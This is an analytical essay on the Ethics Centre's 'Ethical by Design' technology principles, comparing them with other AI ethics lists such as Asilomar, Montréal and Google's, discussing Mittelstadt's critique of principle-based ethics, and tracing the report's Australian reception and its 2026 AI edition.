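*Ethical by Design* leaves out some problems peculiar to AI because its principles have to apply to any technology, even a wheelbarrow. It has nothing like the five Asilomar principles on longer-term issues, which include strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. It also has no equivalent of the Montréal Declaration's rule that people should easily be able to tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. But its breadth makes it harder to take the technology for granted.

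Most of the AI lists assume more readily than "Ethical by Design" that the technology should be built. According to the introduction to the Asilomar principles, AI's continued development will offer "amazing opportunities", and none of the headings in the EU, OECD or Australian lists is about whether to build a system.

Google did ask. Its 2018 text ruled out four kinds of AI:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
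- weapons, and other technologies made mainly to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's exclusion for overall harm still allows a risky technology if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Beard and Longstaff would not accept those benefits as an excuse for breaching any of their other principles.

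Google was more definite about weapons, however, and its 2018 principles ruled out building AI for them. The Montréal Declaration requires a human to make any decision to kill, and the Asilomar principles call only for countries to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Beard and Longstaff don't choose between keeping a human in charge and refusing to build. Their principle of "ought before can" obliges a team to ask whether it should build a weapon, but doesn't give an answer.

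### Disagreements with Montréal

The Montréal Declaration is the most detailed of the six lists on several subjects that "Ethical by Design" covers, and the two documents sometimes conflict, for example on blame. Under the Montréal Declaration, if an AI system is proven reliable and people have used it as intended, it is not reasonable to blame its developers or users for the harm it does. Beard and Longstaff hold designers responsible above all for a system's intended purpose. Suppose a company builds a reliable system for tracking dissidents, and a government uses it for that purpose. The system would violate other parts of the declaration, but the clause on blame would excuse its designers. Beard and Longstaff's rule is better in this case because it holds the designers responsible.

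The declaration is stronger than "Ethical by Design" on unpaid work. It asks that users' digital activity be recognised as labour that creates value. Users of reCAPTCHA unknowingly trained Google's AI, and "Ethical by Design" suggested only telling them and letting them opt out. That may not be enough if their activity is labour.

The documents also differ on what to do when principles conflict. The declaration doesn't rank its principles and lets people give one more weight than another depending on the circumstances. This avoids condemning a whole product for a single failing feature, but it also makes it easier for a company to decide that an inconvenient principle carries little weight in a particular case.

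### Privacy, transparency and safety

Most of the AI lists have headings for privacy, transparency and safety. "Ethical by Design" has no principle for any of these, but covers them in rules and suggestions under other headings.

"Ethical by Design" treats privacy largely as a matter of ownership. Under "user sovereignty", users own whatever their use of a technology produces, including data, and can transfer it through a readable agreement or for payment. Under "rights custodianship", designers who hold users' data must respect the users' rights as they would want their own respected. The Greens/European Free Alliance, a group in the European Parliament, had already rejected data ownership in a 2016 position that Clarke reproduces, objecting that it treats data as a commodity when data protection is a fundamental right. The Montréal Declaration is also stricter than the report, requiring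 that access to a digital service not depend on giving up control of personal data.

Ownership also gives little protection to people who aren't users. Someone filmed by a neighbour's doorbell camera hasn't used it, so they have produced nothing to own. The report's rule on non-user immunity might help them, but it doesn't specify what the camera's designer should do with the footage.

Two of the report's rules address transparency: the one on provenance, which covers data as well as devices, and one called "show your work". The second requires a public statement of what a technology is for, what good it will do and why any harms are justified. Makers of classified technology would give the statement to an authorised independent body instead. The rule reveals the designer's reasoning but doesn't require a system's individual decisions to be explainable, whereas the OECD and Australian lists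 both include explainability as a heading. The report's rule on complaints partly fills this gap, because a fair hearing may require transparent decisions.

The Asilomar list has a different gap. Its two transparency principles cover only finding out why an AI system caused harm and explaining judicial decisions. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called them "much too narrow". "Show your work" would add the missing account of purpose.

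On safety, Beard and Longstaff suggest "harm metrics", which show designers when and how badly a product is hurting people, and "harm quarantines", such as a circuit breaker that disconnects a misused device. Both help once something has started to go wrong. The Montréal Declaration sets strict requirements for reliability and security before a product reaches the market. Beard and Longstaff also want rigorous testing before release, but they put it under accessibility, mainly to stop designs from excluding people. They say little about protecting a system from attackers.

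The report covers many of the same topics, but a team has to read two of its principles together to work out its privacy duties. For an AI product, the EU or Australian headings would be a better first checklist.

### Mittelstadt's argument against relying on principles

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted that any of these lists would achieve much. He argued that principles had worked reasonably well in medicine because medicine had four things that AI development lacked.

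- **Common aims and duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have fiduciary duties, meaning that they must put the patient's interests first. AI developers, users and the people affected may want different things, and a company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has built up its norms over centuries, often after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines, and may never see the effects of their decisions.
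- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents help doctors turn principles into decisions. AI developers have to work out for themselves what "fairness" or "dignity" requires, and reasonable people disagree about both.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer whose professional association expels them can usually carry on working.

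His point about contested words matters most for lists of principles. Two companies can both commit to fairness and then build incompatible systems. Their agreement on the word does not justify either company's interpretation, so each has to defend its own at every step from principle to product. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, for example, both sides wanted fairness but meant conflicting standards by it.

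Mittelstadt also cites research on codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

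### How far the report answers him

Beard and Longstaff had conceded part of this a year earlier, writing that their framework "isn't a silver bullet" and that malpractice and exploitation persist in medicine despite its clear guidelines. Their main remedy is education that leads technologists to see themselves as people with particular ethical commitments. They illustrate this with the story of a young American marine in Vietnam pointing his rifle at a woman's head. His officer said "Marines don't do that" instead of reciting military law, and the marine lowered the weapon.

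The story supports Mittelstadt's argument more than it rebuts it. The officer's words worked because they recalled the marine, as Beard and Longstaff say, to "a long-standing warrior tradition". Mittelstadt complains that AI developers have no comparable tradition. Education might create one eventually, but a manager in 2018 could not have stopped a harmful product by saying that developers don't do that.

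The report's method is more practical than a list of principles alone, because Beard and Longstaff also supply questions and worked cases. Sparrow (2023), in *Technology ethics assessment*, finds that lists of principles are usually too abstract to help much in concrete cases. He argues that lists of open questions are good at revealing ethical issues but need principles or consultation to settle how much each issue matters. Even with both principles and questions, the report doesn't settle how to weigh competing values.

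Beard and Longstaff also deliberately leave the technical solutions to designers. Mittelstadt considers this a weakness because it lets developers interpret contested principles as they see fit. His evidence partly supports both sides. He reports that people often follow codes in letter rather than spirit, or treat them as checklists, which is the culture of compliance that Beard and Longstaff feared. But the meta-analysis suggests that culture without enforcement is not enough. The report's requirement that designers justify their choices in public is a sensible compromise, provided that someone has the power to reject a bad justification.

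"Ethical by Design" is weakest on enforcement. It proposes outside checks but doesn't say who would carry them out, and it specifies no penalty for a designer who ignores them. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, along with independent audits and binding accountability. Beard and Longstaff left governments to decide on legal compulsion.

*Ethical by Design* offers little guidance on conflicting aims. It says that designers can, and perhaps should, refuse what the market demands, but it does not discuss what happens to an employee who refuses. Mittelstadt warned that such people often suffer serious personal consequences, and wanted AI ethics to examine businesses as well as individuals. Beard and Longstaff recognise that underpaying staff or avoiding tax would conflict with their principles, but they treat these as matters of general business ethics and leave them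 outside the framework.

### What became of the other lists

What later happened to the lists supports some of Mittelstadt's doubts. In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and dropped the section on applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance, which it could do because it had set those limits itself.

The EU guidelines had more lasting influence. In 2019 FERMA, a federation of European risk management associations, noted that they were not legally binding but could shape future legislation. The Victorian Law Reform Commission records that the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them in a recital, an introductory passage explaining the law's purpose. The guidelines therefore contributed to binding rules, although the recital imposes no duties.

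The OECD's principles were also not legally binding when it introduced them, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* explains. In May 2024 the OECD revised them to deal more directly with privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information (OECD, 2024). By then they had 47 adherents, including the EU.

Voluntary lists of AI principles are still appearing. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced a new one on 4 December 2026, after King Charles III convened AI leaders in Scotland that September. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The principles call for human accountability, prudence with the most advanced AI, and a fair sharing of its benefits and burdens, but are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. John Lazar, president of the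 Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said that engineers now had to turn them into responsible practice, which Mittelstadt had called the real work of AI ethics seven years earlier.

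## How Australia received the report, and the AI edition of 2026

In 2019 Beard presented the principles to software designers, and a discussion paper for the Australian government cited the report. A researcher at Monash University applied four of the principles to smart cities in 2025. The Ethics Centre published an AI edition of the report in 2026.

### Beard's work with Atlassian

Beard (2019) presented seven principles in a recorded talk, *How to build good technology*, at a Las Vegas conference held by Atlassian, an Australian software company. The Centre posted the recording in May 2019 with a link to the report.

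In September Atlassian published an article by Beard on ethical design. The article doesn't name the 2018 report, but Atlassian's note on Beard credits him as its co-author. He recommended five exercises:

- Hold a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the product has failed ethically and works back to the causes.
- Ask what the whole project is for, so that a small team doesn't unknowingly help to build a Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*.
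- Ask other people to find ethical faults in the product, much as security testers try to break into a system.
- Work out how people would use the product if they had only the design to go on.
- Be willing to defend the team's decisions in public.

A team can use these more easily than the principles, because each one would fit into a meeting. The order is slightly odd, though, because Beard has the fault-finders ask whether the team should have taken on the project at all, and they start work once the product exists. That is too late under "ought before can". The question fits better in the pre-mortem, where the team also asks whether it can reduce the risks enough to go ahead.

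Beard supported legal regulation more firmly than he and Longstaff had in 2018. He now rejected the hope that ethical companies could regulate themselves, and argued that the least powerful people need law and regulation they can rely on.

The talk and the article brought the principles to an industry audience, but they aren't evidence that Atlassian or any other company designed its products differently as a result.

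### Data61's discussion paper

Independent researchers took up the report in April 2019, when Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) proposed an ethics framework for Australia in *Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote it for Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. The federal industry department funded the work and invited public comment on it.

Dawson and colleagues cite "Ethical by Design" in their introduction as an overview of why an ethical approach to technology matters. They say they developed their own paper in keeping with its idea of an "ethical equilibrium" that satisfies a broad range of attitudes. Beard and Longstaff's term was "reflective equilibrium", which involves revising one's judgements and principles. People could satisfy a broad range of attitudes by bargaining, without any such revision. But Beard and Longstaff had encouraged the looser reading by promising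 that a good equilibrium would appeal to many people.

#### Monitoring employees' moods

Dawson and colleagues apply the report more practically in a passage about Westpac, an Australian bank that was exploring facial recognition to monitor its employees' moods. They use the principle of non-instrumentalism, which they take to mean that the machine should serve people and not the other way round, to compare two possible uses of the technology. An employer might log people's smiles and discipline those who didn't look happy enough, in order to please customers and make more money, which would treat employees as components. Or an employer might offer timely psychological help to people under stress, which Dawson and colleagues think could be defensible if employees were free not to take part.

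This is a good use of the principle, because the same software could serve either purpose and someone reviewing only the code might not be able to tell which. But the test depends heavily on the employer's goal, which outsiders can't easily check and which may change once the cameras are in place. An employer may also want both healthier staff and higher profits. Employees' freedom to refuse isn't worth much either if managers hold a refusal against them. Beard and Longstaff's demand for evidence that a third party can check would help outsiders verify the employer's goal, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure on employees to agree.

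#### What the framework left out

Dawson and colleagues call non-instrumentalism a key principle for surveillance technology but leave it out of their eight core principles for AI. Their sample risk assessment has columns for privacy, fairness and physical harm, among others, but none for treating people as parts of a machine. A team using only the core principles and the risk assessment could miss the main objection to the smile monitor. The government's final principles of November 2019 have no heading for non-instrumentalism either, though "human-centred values" may cover some of the same ground.

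Other ideas in the discussion paper, such as weighing net benefits and treating like situations alike, resemble ideas in the 2018 report. Dawson and colleagues don't credit Beard and Longstaff where they set out these ideas, and both ideas are much older than either document, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

The two documents differ on how far society can hold back technology. Dawson and colleagues agree that people can change technology's outcomes and that technology isn't value-neutral. But they also write that AI "will not wait for government or society to catch up", and that blocking all of it is no more an option than cutting off the internet. Many of the people they consulted feared that too much regulation would drive innovation offshore. This fear is a national version of "someone else will build it", an excuse that Beard and Longstaff rejected. Still, Dawson and colleagues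 allow that governments might ban particularly harmful technologies, and "ought before can" requires only case-by-case decisions of that kind.

### The Human Rights Commission

The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, was studying AI in the same period and started from human rights law instead of ethical theory. Its *Discussion Paper* (2019) proposed that AI should comply with human rights law, minimise harm and be accountable.

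The Commission also observed that new technologies are often "beta tested" on vulnerable or disadvantaged people. This complicates Beard and Longstaff's suggestion that companies recruit diverse testers so that a design doesn't exclude anyone. Being a tester helps people only if they know they are testing something and can stop, and someone who depends on a welfare payment can't stop using the system that calculates it.

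The Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) recommended stronger laws on facial recognition and a new AI Safety Commissioner, who would advise government and business and build up regulators' expertise. Beard and Longstaff had left open what the law should require and who should check designers' evidence. The Commission partly answered the first question, but its proposed commissioner would be an adviser and would not inspect products before they went on sale.

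### An application to smart cities

In *The Role of Smart Cities in Ethical Design Framework*, Chen (2025) applied *Ethical by Design* to academic research on cities that use digital technology to run their services. Chen narrowed more than 2,700 search results to 40 studies and sorted the problems they described under four of the report's principles: self-determination, fairness, accessibility and purpose.

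Chen's examples include New York's free internet kiosks, which the city placed disproportionately in affluent neighbourhoods, and Britain's number-plate cameras. More than 8,300 of these cameras record about 30 million vehicle movements a day, and drivers cannot limit their participation. The fairness principle works well for the kiosks because it identifies both the fault and the remedy, which is to put them where people lack internet access. The cameras are a harder case because anyone in a stolen car would opt out if drivers were allowed to. The principle of self-determination explains what is wrong with being recorded, but it doesn't help a city decide how much recording public safety can justify. Chen leaves out the principle of net benefit, which at least raises that question.

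Chen also uses the fairness principle to criticise Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated data matching to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments and imposed wrongful debts on many vulnerable people. Unfairness was only part of the problem, since the debts would have been just as wrong if the scheme had charged rich and poor alike. The principle of responsibility, also missing from Chen's four, applies more directly to officials who demand money without making sure that people owe it.

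Chen writes that the Beard and Longstaff framework "has gained prominence", but cites only the 2018 report itself for this. Chen also cites the report to support the need for enforceable safeguards, although Beard and Longstaff specify no penalties. The study is evidence that someone outside the Centre found the principles useful for organising a subject, but not that city governments use them.

### The planned follow-ups

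Beard and Longstaff described their report as the first stage of a much longer project. They planned talks, consulting, informal training and hackathons, as well as a "sophisticated ethical design resource" for use within companies. They also wanted to develop harm metrics, readable user agreements and transparent provenance, and to make recommendations about technologies of public concern, including recommendations on how driverless cars should behave in a crash.

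The talks went ahead, and the Centre now offers consulting on AI. Beard's five exercises partly served as a design resource, though they were only the length of an article. The AI edition comes closer to being one because it includes case studies, design challenges and practices for implementation. It also makes recommendations about a technology of public concern, though AI is a much broader subject than crash scenarios.

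The Centre's announcements of the AI edition don't mention harm metrics, or the plan for independent assurance and a mark for approved products. By 2019, according to Dawson and colleagues, Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, had proposed something similar to the mark, with qualified experts certifying ethical AI, and his office was exploring the idea. Dawson and colleagues don't connect his proposal with Beard and Longstaff's. Finkel's scheme was to be voluntary, so careless developers could have ignored it unless their customers insisted on a certificate.

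### The AI edition of May 2026

The Centre released *Ethical by Design: Good Technology Principles for AI* on 11 May 2026. Its author, Aubrey Blanche, directs the Centre's ethical advisory work. According to the edition's web page, she previously spent more than 13 years in multinational technology companies, advising on organisational responsibility, and her research has included the effects of AI on queer and disabled users.

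The Ethics Centre introduced the edition in *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), where it maintains that "the ethical foundations haven't shifted" since 2018 and that only the application is new. The announcement doesn't list the eight principles by name, but the 2018 report also had eight, counting its governing principle. The Centre mentions respect for human dignity, anticipating harm and serving a genuine purpose, which correspond to the 2018 principles of non-instrumentalism, responsibility and purpose.

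The Centre now attaches three tests to the edition's central question, "ought before can". An organisation should ask whether an AI system's purpose is legitimate, its means are ethical and its costs are fairly distributed. The first two match Beard and Longstaff's questions about goals and means, but their third question was about unintended effects. Asking about costs is a useful addition, because a company can know what burdens its system will place on other people and still go ahead.

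The Ethics Centre exaggerates how much has changed when it describes AI in 2018 as largely a specialist concern, debated in laboratories and at conferences. Its own 2018 report discussed COMPAS and the Facebook mood experiment. A year later, Dawson and colleagues wrote that such technologies were "already here".

#### Three new subjects

The Centre says the edition gives more attention to three problems: the environmental harm from training and running AI, the hidden labour behind it, and synthetic content.

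The environmental impact of AI fits easily into the 2018 principles. Beard and Longstaff already counted damage to the environment as a harm, and their rule on moral hazard covers people who live with the effects of a data centre but may never use the models it runs.

The AI edition makes a bigger change on labour by covering data annotators, who label the examples that AI systems learn from, and content moderators. For reCAPTCHA, Beard and Longstaff suggested telling users and letting them opt out, but that remedy is of little use to an annotator who already knows what the work is for and needs the wages. They had also left underpaid staff to general business ethics, so including annotators and moderators widens the framework's scope, even if the principles keep the same names.

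Synthetic content raises the question of who is responsible when an AI system produces something nobody asked for. The Centre's examples include an invented legal precedent and a hiring recommendation that repeats a historical bias. The 2018 principles can deal with the invented precedent fairly well, since designers must be honest about a product's limits and lawyers are responsible for checking citations. The hiring recommendation is harder to deal with if neither the designer nor the employer can tell why the system preferred one candidate.

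The Centre acknowledges that some AI systems produce outputs "their own designers do not intend and cannot fully explain", and that these systems don't fit neatly into older frameworks. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim that designers can predict how people will use their work if they take the time. A designer who can't predict what a system will produce is even less able to predict everything people will do with it. The lack of a test for what designers should have foreseen is therefore a bigger problem than it was in 2018.

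#### Advice for organisations that buy AI

Beard and Longstaff wrote mainly for designers, whereas the Centre addresses the AI edition to anyone deciding "whether and how to deploy AI" in an organisation. This suits Australia, where Dawson and colleagues expected many organisations to import ready-made AI. But buyers can't apply the principles in the same way as designers. A company that buys a hiring tool didn't choose the training data or set the annotators' wages. It can question the supplier, restrict how its staff use the tool, or refuse to buy it. Beard and Longstaff place the burden of proof on the people who made the design decisions, and a buyer can meet it only with the supplier's help.

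Each principle in the AI edition comes with practical actions. The Ethics Centre adds in a media release, *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), that it will base its advice to organisations adopting AI on the edition. This gives the principles a regular way to influence company decisions, which they lacked in 2018. It would also make the Centre a poor choice to check the same clients' products, because the 2018 plan for assurance required an independent third party.

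#### Human control

In 2018 Beard and Longstaff wrote that "Humanity remains in control of our own destiny". Their reason was that human choices lie behind every technology, but they added in brackets that people might at some point lose control of the specific actions and effects of the technologies they create.

The bracketed concession is more serious than they acknowledge. If people lost control of a technology with large enough effects, they could also lose control of their future. They would be responsible for the loss because it began with their free choices, but those choices wouldn't give them a way to reverse it. Beard and Longstaff had made much the same point in their reply to Pinker.

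The Centre's 2026 announcements also emphasise choice. It accepts that companies are under pressure to adopt AI quickly, but denies that this changes what they ought to do. It doesn't discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI. An employer choosing hiring software may not need that discussion, since it can stop using the product, but a company developing much more capable systems does, because it has to decide whether to build a system before knowing whether it will be able to stop that system.
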